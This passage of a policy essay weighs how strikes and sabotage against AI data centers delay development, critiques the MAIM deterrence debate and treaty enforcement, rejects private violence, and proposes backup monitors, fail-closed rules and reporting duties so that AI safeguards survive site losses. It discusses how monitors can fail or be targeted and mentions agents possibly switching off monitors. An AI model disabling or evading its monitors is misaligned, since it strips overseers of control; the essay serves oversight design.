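Nine months is a reasonable value for *d*. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. Total computing capacity has nearly the same doubling time, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 2.6-fold in a year.

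| Share of computing power lost | Delay from the formula | Lag after 18 months if planned deliveries continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.3 months |
| 30% | 4.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 50% | 9 months | 1.7 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 3.3 months |

The formula assumes that a developer who loses 30% of its chips also buys 30% fewer from then on. That could happen if the attack cuts its income or frightens its investors. But if the chips already ordered keep arriving, the loss matters less as the total grows. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, loses 50, and had planned to have 400 after 18 months. It will have 350 instead, which puts it only 1.7 months behind schedule.

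Better software also shortens the delay. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months, effective computing power doubles every four and a half months, and losing half the chips sets progress back by four and a half months instead of nine. The nine-month doubling time for chips could be too low. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time were 12 months, losing 30% of the chips would cause a delay of 6.2 months, before accounting for better software.

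Reallocating the surviving chips can cancel the delay. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, of which its leading developer uses 20, and an attack destroys half of the total. If the government then gives that developer half of what remains, it has 25 units, more than before the attack. The project the attacker feared speeds up, while other users are left with less computing power.

Some losses last longer than the formula suggests, because even undamaged chips need a working building, as Yandex's idle supercomputers showed.

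### What the largest site is worth in days

The AI data center with the most computing power has the equivalent of about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Epoch AI estimates. The world had about 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, in Epoch AI's rough estimate. Ten months of growth at 2.6-fold a year would bring that to about 35 million, so the largest site has about 3% of the total. Losing it would cost the world

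9 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.4 months,

or about 12 days.

The world total is uncertain because newly delivered chips take time to come online and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired ones. Electricity provides a separate check. The site with the most power for its computers, which is not the site discussed above, has about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is 6.9% of the 15,100 megawatts at the 96 sites Epoch AI covers. Its share of the world total must be smaller because many other sites exist, but even a 6.9% loss would cause a delay of less than a month.

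Destroying the largest site could cause a somewhat longer delay in the future. The record for computing power in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the world total doubles about every nine months. If both trends continue for another year, the largest site's share would rise to about 4% and the delay to 16 days.

The company that depends on the site would lose far more time. If it had 3 million chips in all, losing 1.1 million would set it back about six months. But if a competitor is two months behind and nobody attacks it, the competitor would release an equally advanced model only two months after the first company would have.

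A company whose site was damaged could also rent chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million chips operating at the end of 2025.

### Weighing the delay against the damage

Suppose that in normal operation, a developer's models have a small chance *h* each month of causing a serious failure. After an attack, the developer runs them for *T* months with some safeguards missing, and during that time the chance is *k* times as high. The degraded operation then adds roughly

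(*k* − 1) × *h* × *T*

to the chance of a serious failure. With *h* = 0.2%, *k* = 4 and *T* = 3 months, this comes to

3 × 0.2% × 3 = 1.8 percentage points.

If the attack destroyed 30% of the computing power and so caused a delay of 4.6 months, each month of delay would have to reduce the risk from later models by about 0.4 percentage points for the attack to break even.

All these inputs are invented. Nobody has published *h* or *k* for a frontier developer. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

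| Input | Range tried | Reduction in later risk needed per month gained |
|---|---|---|
| *h*, normal monthly chance of failure | 0.02% to 1% | 0.04 to 1.9 points |
| *k*, increase while safeguards are missing | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.06 to 1.2 points |
| *T*, length of degraded operation | 1 to 6 months | 0.1 to 0.8 points |
| *D*, delay gained | 9 down to 1.4 months | 0.2 to 1.3 points |

The normal chance of failure, *h*, matters most because it is the hardest to estimate. Doubling *h* has the same effect as doubling *T*, but outsiders can observe roughly how long an outage lasts. An estimate of *h* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

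The model also treats all serious failures as equally bad, which understates the case for attacking. The failure during recovery might be a deleted database, while the later AI model might help someone start a pandemic. If the later failure is a hundred times worse, each month gained needs to reduce its risk by only 0.004 points. Someone who expects a catastrophe from the next generation of models could reasonably consider a few months of weakened filters a minor harm by comparison.

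However, an attack can also cause harm on the scale of the later catastrophe. If one nuclear power attacks another's data centers and this adds a 1% chance of a comparably destructive war, each of the 4.6 months of delay has to reduce later risk by more than 0.2 percentage points to offset that risk, even if no model ever misbehaves.

The months gained also help only if somebody uses them well. A reduction of 0.4 percentage points is one-fiftieth of a later risk of 20%, which a month of good safety research might conceivably achieve, but it is one-fifth of a later risk of 2%, which is much less plausible. A developer short of chips may also cut safety research. If an attack delays that research as much as it delays the dangerous model, the developer is no better prepared when the model arrives.

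### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might threaten sabotage to protect themselves from one another, which could make AI safer as a side effect by slowing the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this idea, MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

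Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it alone might be able to overpower every other state, even those with nuclear weapons, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop a state's project whether or not they expect it to succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that states will hold back from a bid for dominance because they know rivals will notice it and are able to disable it. The name for this, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which nuclear powers don't attack because they expect devastating retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers and that governments should make it more stable.

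In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states will behave this way. They complain that the original paper blurs a prediction with a recommendation, and they assess it only as a prediction. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered them and other critics in September 2025.

#### Would rivals recognize a bid for dominance?

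A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a state can approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". They add that a state could hide its project or spread it over many sites, and that even if the project were open, other states might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI is.

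They also question whether being first would bring dominance. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States and might have been able to steal the leader's model weights. Rivals might also protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against a state with better AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research needed to build their successors, would be a useful red line. The original paper imagines 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Under those conditions, even a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, so the small gap between the two countries is less reassuring than it seems.

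Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that if those projections prove too optimistic, states could agree on earlier red lines.

They also argue that a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. The generals haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold.

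That comparison helps less than it seems to, because everyone can see when a power grid has failed, but research happens inside a company, and people may hand it over to AI one task at a time. For example, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. A rival that obtained those figures would see very fast growth, but no particular day on which assistance became full automation. Wildeford and Delaney seem right that a government would have trouble telling when another state had started a recursion, even though that is a clear red line in principle.

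Sabotage may also make a state's next bid for AI dominance harder to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. After the June 2025 strikes on that program, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

#### Could they stop it?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that runs from espionage through hidden sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground, because construction could take three to five times as long as usual and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

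Wildeford and Delaney reply that the owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. Nobody knows how well such attacks would work, and a state that isn't confident an attack would succeed can't convincingly threaten one.

The delay formula mostly supports the critics. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect sabotage to stop superintelligence forever. They hope to hold it off for "some years", until states can set up a more stable arrangement. For a single loss of computing power to cost three years, the attacker would have to destroy

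1 − 2^(−36/9) ≈ 94%

of it. Merely to keep a rival's computing power from growing, the attacker would have to destroy half of it every nine months, provided the rival kept rebuilding at the same rate. This would be closer to a long war than to a limited act of sabotage.

The rival or its investors might give up before then. The formula also counts only chips, so it leaves out sabotage that ruins a training run without damaging hardware. After such sabotage, the developer could usually restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, and would lose weeks or months rather than years.

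#### Would the threat restrain anyone?

Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues raised what may be the most serious objection, as Hendrycks and Khoja recount it. A state loses its project whether it halts or continues and suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to halt.

Suppose a state has a chance *s* of reaching superintelligence before anyone stops it, and that success is worth *V*. If its rivals do stop it, it loses the project and also suffers some extra cost *X*. Compared with halting now, continuing pays on average if

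*s* × *V* > (1 − *s*) × *X*.

If *X* is zero, any chance of success is worth taking. If *X* is a quarter of *V*, the state should continue only if its chance of success is above 20%. The threat therefore deters only by adding a cost beyond the loss of the project. The largest extra costs are near the top of the escalation ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

Threats at that level are also the hardest to believe. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might mistake a sincere Chinese threat for a bluff. The United States could also reject MAIM and instead protect its projects, hide their progress and promise massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this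 risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Growing interference would push that state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. They say that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out an attack, because rivals act as soon as they see a threat. They also argue that most of the dangers critics describe come from a race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM.

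The last point is fair, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage make a race less dangerous. The claim about intentions is weaker, because a state may strengthen its data centers either to bid for dominance or because it has seen drones hit ordinary ones. The UAE, for example, is considering underground construction in response to Iran's strikes. If rivals treat such protection as a hostile act, a state guarding against one enemy could provoke another.

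By mid-October 2026, data centers had been attacked more than two dozen times in wartime. This weakens one of the critics' objections, Wildeford and Delaney's claim that people regard missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale". But all of these attacks took place in wars that had started for other reasons, so they are weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war over a training run.

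#### What happens to the models at a damaged site?

In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would not endanger residents, and using inspections to distinguish threatening projects from those that only answer customers' questions. Wildeford and Delaney focus on whether MAIM would work and whether it would lead to war. Neither they nor Hendrycks and Khoja discuss what a model would do if an attack destroyed its monitor but left enough chips to run it.

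This is a serious omission, because MAIM is aimed at the systems that most need supervision. A project that has delegated its research to thousands of AI agents probably has a higher normal chance of failure than a company that runs a chatbot. If *h* is 1% instead of 0.2% and the other inputs stay the same, three months of degraded operation add about 9 percentage points of risk instead of 1.8. The people in charge would also believe that an enemy was trying to stop them, which would make them less likely to pause the agents and repair the monitor.

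An attack that stops the whole project avoids this problem while the project is stopped. Limited sabotage may not avoid it, so the least violent attacks may be among the worst for supervision. The case for MAIM relies on limited sabotage to keep the risk of war down.

Hidden sabotage can also make safety problems harder to diagnose, because it is meant to leave the developer with a disappointing model and no clear explanation. If the model ignores an instruction during a test, its developers may suspect a foreign agency, an ordinary bug or a real tendency to disobey. If they wrongly blame sabotage, they could restore an older copy of the model and repeat the training that caused the problem.

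Defenders of MAIM have a good answer in their own proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could eventually share off-switches and verify each other's projects. A shared switch could stop the models while their monitors were still working. But states would have to trust the switch and each other's reports, and they resort to sabotage when they lack that trust.

### Strikes to enforce a treaty

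Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that states use force to uphold a worldwide ban on large training runs. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for the ban to be indefinite and argued that states should track advanced chips and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a similar case for an international ban, with force as a last resort, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

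The two authors expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. On that assumption, enforcement is easily justified under the break-even model, since almost any delay outweighs the failures that might follow a strike. Someone who puts the risk at a few percent would get a different answer from the same model. Most of the disagreement over such strikes is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

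A treaty would fix some of MAIM's weaknesses. States would agree in advance on what counts as a violation, so they would not have to guess what would provoke a rival to attack. An accused state could avoid an attack by admitting inspectors. A government that had stopped its own large training runs could not be using the strike to get ahead.

Enforcement would also delay the target longer than sabotage during a race would, because the delay depends on how quickly the target can replace its chips. If every major chip-producing country honored the treaty, a violator might need three years to double its computing power instead of nine months, so losing half of it would set the violator back three years.

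Mistaken accusations are a serious danger. Suppose the treaty's monitors watch 500 large sites, one of which is breaking the rules. Their methods detect a real violation 95% of the time and wrongly accuse an innocent site 1% of the time. They can then expect about 0.95 correct accusations and

499 × 0.01 ≈ 5

false ones, so only about one accusation in six is right. That is good enough evidence for sending an inspector but terrible evidence for sending a bomber. A treaty would need an inspection between the accusation and any use of force, and a state that had something to hide would use that time to hide it.

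Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary ban would fail because armed forces want the very abilities it would prohibit and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They write: "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." Hendrycks and Khoja later presented deterrence as a path toward enforceable agreements, so their position is closer to Yudkowsky's than the names of the proposals suggest. In both plans, states would use force to prevent a forbidden project. The main difference is whether states agree on what to forbid before they make threats or as a result of them.

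A strike to enforce a treaty could still leave a dangerous model running. If the violator has kept a copy of the weights at a smaller site, the violator may restart the model there without its earlier safeguards and with more reason to hide it. The enforcing state would need to locate the copies as well as the chips.

### Violence by individuals

The case for treaty enforcement does not justify private attacks where governments have failed to act. Arson or a bomb at a data center could kill night staff or firefighters, who have no say over AI, and an attack on a researcher or executive is an attempt to injure or kill someone. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal was for governments to enforce an international agreement, not for individuals to use violence.

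Violence would not achieve its aim either. Permanently destroying one-twentieth of the largest site's computing power would remove about 0.15% of the world's total and, by the formula, cause a delay of about 14 hours. The owner could rent replacements, and competitors would not have to stop.

Attacking people would not cause much more delay than attacking sites. Thousands of researchers around the world know how to train large models, and a company can replace even its chief executive. A murder could also remove someone who was arguing for caution inside the company, since outsiders often can't tell who is doing so.

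Even for someone certain that AI will kill everyone, a 14-hour delay would be worth something only if the attack had no other effects. The attack could also damage safeguards and give the company a good excuse to refuse access to independent evaluators. Its safety staff might spend weeks on the emergency instead of on the next model. Campaigners for regulation would have to explain that they had no connection with the attacker, and some politicians would stop meeting them. All of these effects make a catastrophe harder to prevent, so they deserve more weight the more someone fears AI.

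The logic of deterrence doesn't apply to individual attackers either. A government can tell a rival how to avoid an attack and keep its word if the rival complies, but a lone attacker can't credibly promise the same, because nobody can be sure that the attacker, or the next one, will stop. A company that gave in would be no safer and would show other violent people that threats work.

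## Designs and rules that keep safeguards working

No cloud company can promise that its buildings will survive a war. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that customers in the Gulf may ask AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google for assurances that the attacks won't recur, which the companies can't reasonably give. But an AI developer can decide in advance what its safeguards will do when it loses a building. Most of the engineering is ordinary, and some of it is cheap. Making sure that managers follow the plan in an emergency is harder, but nuclear and grid regulators have long experience with rules for that.

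### Monitors that outlast a site

The simplest design puts a monitor at every site that runs the model and lets each copy of the model answer only while the monitor beside it is working. The monitors need spare capacity, because a fire at one site sends its traffic to the others. If five sites share the work equally and one burns down, each of the other four receives 25% more requests. If there are only two sites, the remaining one receives twice as many.

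A monitor never has to check more requests than the model beside it can answer, so engineers should size it for the most traffic the model's chips can handle, not for average traffic. For the developer in the earlier example, which uses 70 units of computing power to answer customers, adding a quarter more filter capacity takes about 0.2 more units with the 1% filter and 4.2 more with the 24% filter.

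Someone also has to receive the alarms. US nuclear plants must have two alarm stations, both staffed at all times, and a single act of sabotage of the kind the plant must plan for must not be able to disable both. The rule, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR), also requires an automatic signal when the alarm system fails or switches to backup power. An operator in one station can't change a sensor's status unless the operator in the other knows and agrees.

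An AI developer could copy all of this. The last provision would be especially useful if it also covered AI agents, so that neither an engineer nor an agent could switch off a monitor alone. A large company can afford to staff a second station. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes about five full-time employees.

Two stations in different cities can still fail together if they share a login system or software. As in the beta-factor example, removing the shared part usually helps more than adding a third monitor.

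### Stopping only the dangerous uses

A developer can make high-risk uses fail closed and let the rest fail open. In the earlier example, 240 million requests arrived during a 24-hour monitoring outage. If 2% of them came from high-risk uses, the developer would refuse 4.8 million and answer the other 235.2 million. At one cent per answer, users would lose $48,000, compared with $2.4 million if the developer refused every request.

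The saving may be much smaller in practice, because the most dangerous uses can also be the most valuable. If the 4.8 million requests were steps in agents' work and each was worth a dollar, refusing them would cost $4.8 million.

The developer also has to recognize high-risk requests while its filter is down. This is fairly easy for agents. The developer can give those that can delete records or move money a separate kind of access, which engineers can suspend without reading any requests. Dangerous questions about biology are harder to isolate because they can turn up in any chat. The developer could switch all chats to an older, less capable model with too little knowledge to need the filter. Customers would get worse answers for a few hours, and the developer would have to keep the older model ready to run.

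### Logs and reserved computing power

Copying logs to another region is cheap insurance against losing the evidence. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests an hour and each log entry takes up 10 kilobytes. Keeping 90 days of logs then requires

10 million × 10 kilobytes × 24 × 90 = 216 terabytes.

Storing these logs costs about $4,300 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Agents' logs can be far longer, but even logs 100 times the size would cost less than 1% of the value of the answers to store, if each answer is worth one cent.

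Log copies at a distant site lag behind the originals. If the lag is five minutes, a fire destroys the only record of about 830,000 requests. For the riskiest agents, the developer can remove the gap by making each action wait until the distant site confirms it has the log entry. This slows each action slightly and stops the agent if the connection fails. The copy is also a second set of private conversations that someone could steal, so it needs encryption too.

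Reserving computing power for safeguards prevents managers from giving all the surviving chips to customers. Suppose a developer has reserved 10 units for monitors, filters and tests, and a fire leaves it with 70 units in total. It can then serve 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%, of its customers' requests. The reserve requires no extra computing power before the fire because the developer already uses those units for the same work.

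A promise of computing power can be unreliable when executives decide every quarter whether to keep it, as the experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team showed. A reserve of computing power is more likely to survive if someone who isn't responsible for revenue must approve its release. The same person could check that the reserve is still large enough after each new model, since a filter that needs more computing power would use it up faster.

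### Backup sites chosen in advance

A developer that chooses its backup site before an emergency has time to finish the security review, test the filters there and get legal advice on moving its logs. The backup site needs the same security level as the main one, on RAND's scale or a similar one, because a thief will target the less secure copy of the weights. It should also be far enough away that the same war is unlikely to reach both sites.

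A backup site is the most expensive remedy because its chips sit idle. The developer can reduce the cost by running research and testing there and interrupting that work in an emergency. Ordinary product research is a better choice than safety research, which would stop whenever the main site failed.

Renting the right to use emergency capacity costs less than keeping spare chips idle, but the provider may have sold the same right to several customers. The provider can still help if one customer has a fire, but if a war damages many sites in the same week, the customers will all claim the capacity at once and most will get none.

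### Tests before restarting, and drills

US nuclear plants must test security equipment after every repair or failure before putting it back in service. A plant that has to shut down after a strong earthquake must show that the features it needs for safe operation still work, according to the licensing conditions on eCFR. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit may not resume operation until the regulator allows it, under the technical specifications rule on eCFR.

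When an AI developer tests its filter before readmitting users, one forbidden request is enough if the filter is missing everywhere, but not if it is missing from only some of the servers. Suppose engineers have forgotten to reconnect it on a share *p* of them, and each test request goes to a random server. The chance that *n* tests all miss the fault is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each test has a 10% chance of revealing the fault, 20 tests still have a 12% chance of missing it, and it takes 44 to bring that chance below 1%. If each test has only a 1% chance of revealing it, it takes 459. Testing every server directly is more reliable and may take only minutes. The bigger danger is that the manager under pressure to reopen the service also decides whether it has passed, so somebody else should make that decision.

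Regular tests matter because a backup can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup monitor develops a fault once every five years on average, and only a test reveals it. The fault then goes unnoticed for, on average, half the time between tests. The table gives the chance that the backup is broken when the developer needs it.

| Time between tests | Chance that the backup is broken |
|---|---|
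| One year | 10% |
| Three months | 2.5% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One week | 0.2% |

Nuclear plants test their intrusion alarms at least once every seven days and their communication links with local police every day. An AI developer could run a similar weekly test automatically.

Drills take more effort because they test people as well as machines. A good drill might begin with the login system unavailable and two of the on-call engineers told not to take part. But switching off a real monitor during a drill can cause the gap in monitoring that the drill is meant to prevent, so developers should start with one site and pause its high-risk agents before the drill.

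### How a nuclear plant may suspend its own security

Since 1983, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let nuclear plants depart from their license conditions in an emergency, and in 1986 it extended this to security measures, according to its *NextEra Energy Duane Arnold, LLC; Duane Arnold Energy Center* (2019).

A plant may suspend security measures when doing so is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no obvious alternative within the rules would protect people adequately. It may also suspend them in severe weather to protect its guards, for example by calling them in from an exposed post during a hurricane. Financial loss is not a valid reason in either case.

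A licensed senior operator or, at some reactors, an operator with a newer kind of license must approve the suspension beforehand. In severe weather, the security supervisor or manager must also contribute to the decision. The plant must restore the measures "as soon as conditions permit" and report and document what it did. The reporting rule on eCFR requires the plant to tell the NRC within one hour if an emergency action departs from the plant's technical specifications.

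Broken equipment falls under a different provision. When a camera fails, the plant has a limited time, set in its security plan, to put an equally protective substitute in place, such as a guard who watches the same stretch of fence. It can't just declare a suspension and wait for a repair. An AI developer has few such substitutes, because people can't read 10 million requests an hour. But it could have people check every action of a few agents and pause the others.

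A rule that names who may approve a suspension of security measures can stop working when nobody holds that role. The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa faced this problem because the rule required approval from a licensed senior operator, and the plant would no longer need one after it closed for good. A 1996 amendment let trained fuel handlers approve other emergency departures from requirements at closed plants, but the NRC had never made the same change to the security rule. In 2019 it gave Duane Arnold an exemption, partly because the fuel handlers' training covered plant emergencies. An AI developer's plan could fail in the same way if the only person who can approve a suspension has left the company or can't be reached.

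The nuclear model has weaknesses. The phrase "as soon as conditions permit" sets no deadline, and the person who approves the suspension works for the plant. That person has a license to lose, but no government licenses the people who supervise AI models. Another provision lets plants depart from their licenses in a national security emergency if the government judges that doing so is immediately necessary. A similar exception for AI could let a military model run without its monitor when mistakes would be most dangerous.

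NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes giving nuclear plants more flexibility in how they meet security goals, partly to accommodate new reactor designs. Similar flexibility might suit AI, since a rule that specified today's filters could be out of date within a year.

### How a grid operator replaces a lost control center

North American grid operators need a backup for their control centers so that the electricity grid keeps running if they lose one. *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, the reliability standard EOP-008-2 as reproduced by the regional grid body WECC, gives them at most two hours to bring the backup fully into operation. US regulators approved this version in 2018.

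The standard requires the backup for operators that run transmission lines and balance supply with demand to include "monitoring, control, logging, and alarming". It therefore protects the ability to supervise the grid as well as the supply of electricity. An AI developer needs similar functions to supervise a model.

The primary and backup systems must not depend on each other for the functions the standard requires. Each operator must keep a copy of its plan at both locations, so that a fire at one can't destroy the only copy. The plan must specify who decides to switch to the backup, whom to notify and how to manage the risk during the switch. Once a year, the operator must measure how long the switch takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours.

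A two-hour gap in safety checks would be long for a popular AI model. At 10 million requests an hour, 20 million would go unchecked. A grid operator has to accept such a gap because cutting off the electricity would do more harm than running the grid with limited monitoring for a while. An AI developer can usually pause its model's most dangerous uses, so a rule for AI could reasonably allow a gap of only minutes.

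The standard also doesn't require a second backup, so after an unplanned loss an operator may rely on its only remaining center. If it expects the loss to last more than six months, it has six months to submit a plan for restoring the lost one. That is reasonable for accidents, which seldom strike the same company twice in a month, but attacks can come closer together, as when drones hit three Yandex sites within four days.

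### What a rule for AI developers could require

A rule based on these two models could have the following provisions. The numbers are only suggestions, and a regulator would need evidence from drills to set them.

1. The developer lists its high-risk uses in advance and gives each one a safe state.
2. If the monitor for a high-risk use stops responding, a backup takes over within five minutes or the use enters its safe state.
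3. No single fire, power failure or login fault may disable both the monitor and its backup.
4. The developer may keep a high-risk use running unmonitored only if stopping it would endanger someone's life or health and there is no safer substitute. Lost revenue doesn't count.
5. A named safety officer on duty must approve this exception. It covers only the people who need it and ends after 12 hours unless a second officer renews it.
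6. The developer informs the regulator within an hour and keeps a record of the gap at another site.
7. High-risk uses resume only after someone outside the recovery team has tested the filters, alarms and restored settings.
8. The developer tests its backup monitor every week and holds a full drill every year.
9. If only one monitor is left, high-risk uses may continue for two weeks, after which the developer needs either another monitor or the regulator's permission.

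The fourth provision would help a clinic that uses a model to decide which emergency calls to answer first, but not a retailer whose agents are behind on orders. The ninth provision is the hardest to set, because an overly strict version could let an attacker shut down a company's agents for months by destroying one building, while a loose one could leave them unmonitored after the next strike.

A regulator would also need staff on duty at all hours, because reports sent to meet the one-hour deadline for AI developers could otherwise go unread. US nuclear plants must notify the NRC within 15 minutes of starting a security response to a hostile act, or of hearing from officials that one may occur within the next 12 hours, according to CustomsMobile's *Notification of physical security events*. The NRC has an operations center that takes these calls.

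### What the law required in late 2026

Governments have started to treat data centers as essential, but mainly because so many services depend on them. The UK designated its data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). This was meant to give the government a better view of the industry and closer contact with it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data and Digital Infrastructure* (2024). The designation set no minimum standard for resilience.

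The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centers above a certain size to manage their risks with "appropriate and proportionate measures", under the supervision of the communications regulator, Ofcom. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). *Regulating data centres*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the duties won't take effect as soon as the bill passes, because they depend on further legislation and codes of practice.

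The UK government has also begun to use the bill to deal with AI itself. On October 12, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament of plans for a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later, the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the commentator Elle Smith (2026) complains that a new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. That discretion could be useful here, since an inspector could ask a developer to show what its model does when the monitor loses power.

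Singapore has gone further in regulating physical disruptions. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country's parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7. Large data centers and cloud companies will need licenses, plans for continuing essential operations through disruptions such as fires, floods and power cuts, and a procedure for reporting disruptions to the regulator. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of the company's turnover in Singapore.

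The resilience license applies to data centers that need at least 10 megawatts for their computing equipment. If a developer split a training run among ten sites of 4.8 megawatts, as in the earlier example, each site would fall below that threshold. Sites above 3 megawatts need another license, but the duties announced for it concern energy efficiency.

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires cloud and data center companies to prepare backups, disaster recovery and crisis management, and it covers physical hazards as well as hacking. Its preamble excludes data centers that a company owns and runs only for its own purposes, so a developer's site for internal models might not be covered. A companion directive on critical entities covers threats such as sabotage and natural disasters, but it mostly leaves digital infrastructure to NIS2.

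A legal duty to keep a service running could encourage developers to fail open, because a company could comply by letting its model answer without a filter. Singapore's regulator could prevent this by counting monitors and filters as essential operations in its codes of practice, which were still unfinished in October. Ofcom could do the same in the UK if Parliament gives it the authority.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting safeguards. For systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, it requires automatic logs and a way for a person to stop the system in a safe state. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make these systems robust but doesn't require them. The EU has moved to postpone these requirements beyond their original date of August 2026.

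Reporting duties mostly depend on harm or lost service, as the table shows.

| Rule | What must happen first | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear security | A security response to a hostile act | 15 minutes |
| US nuclear operations | An emergency departure from technical specifications | 1 hour |
| EU's NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered company | 24 hours for an early warning |
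| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents also depends on harm, such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI monitor is down for a day and nobody is hurt, a developer may have nothing to report under any of these laws. The 2022 US federal law on incidents at critical infrastructure doesn't cover a fire either, because it concerns cyber incidents.

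A bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 came closer by counting a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if the failure was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed it after agreeing on amendments that made it more like California's law.

### What a developer could promise

Frontier developers' safety frameworks call for stronger safeguards when a model gains a dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If one of those safeguards is a filter, then to cover a power failure at the site that runs it, the framework would also need to state how long the model may run without the filter, who may extend that time, and whether the company will disclose the lapse afterwards.

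Anthropic accounted publicly for a similar gap when it raised its risk estimate over the contractors' unfiltered chats.

A promise about outages could also have legal force, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking the frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish. If a framework limited operation without monitoring to five minutes, the state could act against a developer that allowed five hours. Cautious developers could therefore bind themselves without waiting for a new law, but the risk of a fine gives every developer a reason to keep its promises vague.

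### Objections to more safeguards

Engineers may object that backups add complexity, and they are partly right. In the beta-factor example, a model with two monitors is without a working one for about 9.5 hours a year if one failure in ten has a shared cause. But the system also needs a switch to change between monitors. If that switch fails 0.2% of the time, it adds about 17 hours and accounts for most of the remaining downtime. The total of 27 hours is still much better than the 88 hours with a single monitor.

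If the model instead needs approval from both monitors, it stops whenever either one fails, which is about 166 hours a year. This design could be right for an agent that controls something dangerous, but the downtime would frustrate chatbot users.

Each additional monitor also gives an attacker another target. A monitor reads private conversations and may be able to stop the model, so someone who takes control of it could spy on users or shut down the service. If the system fails closed, meaning the model stops when its monitor does, an attacker can also stop the model by destroying the monitor. These risks are a good reason to protect monitors as well as the model, and to fail closed only in uses that justify it. They do little to justify failing open, because the same attacker would then have an unmonitored model.

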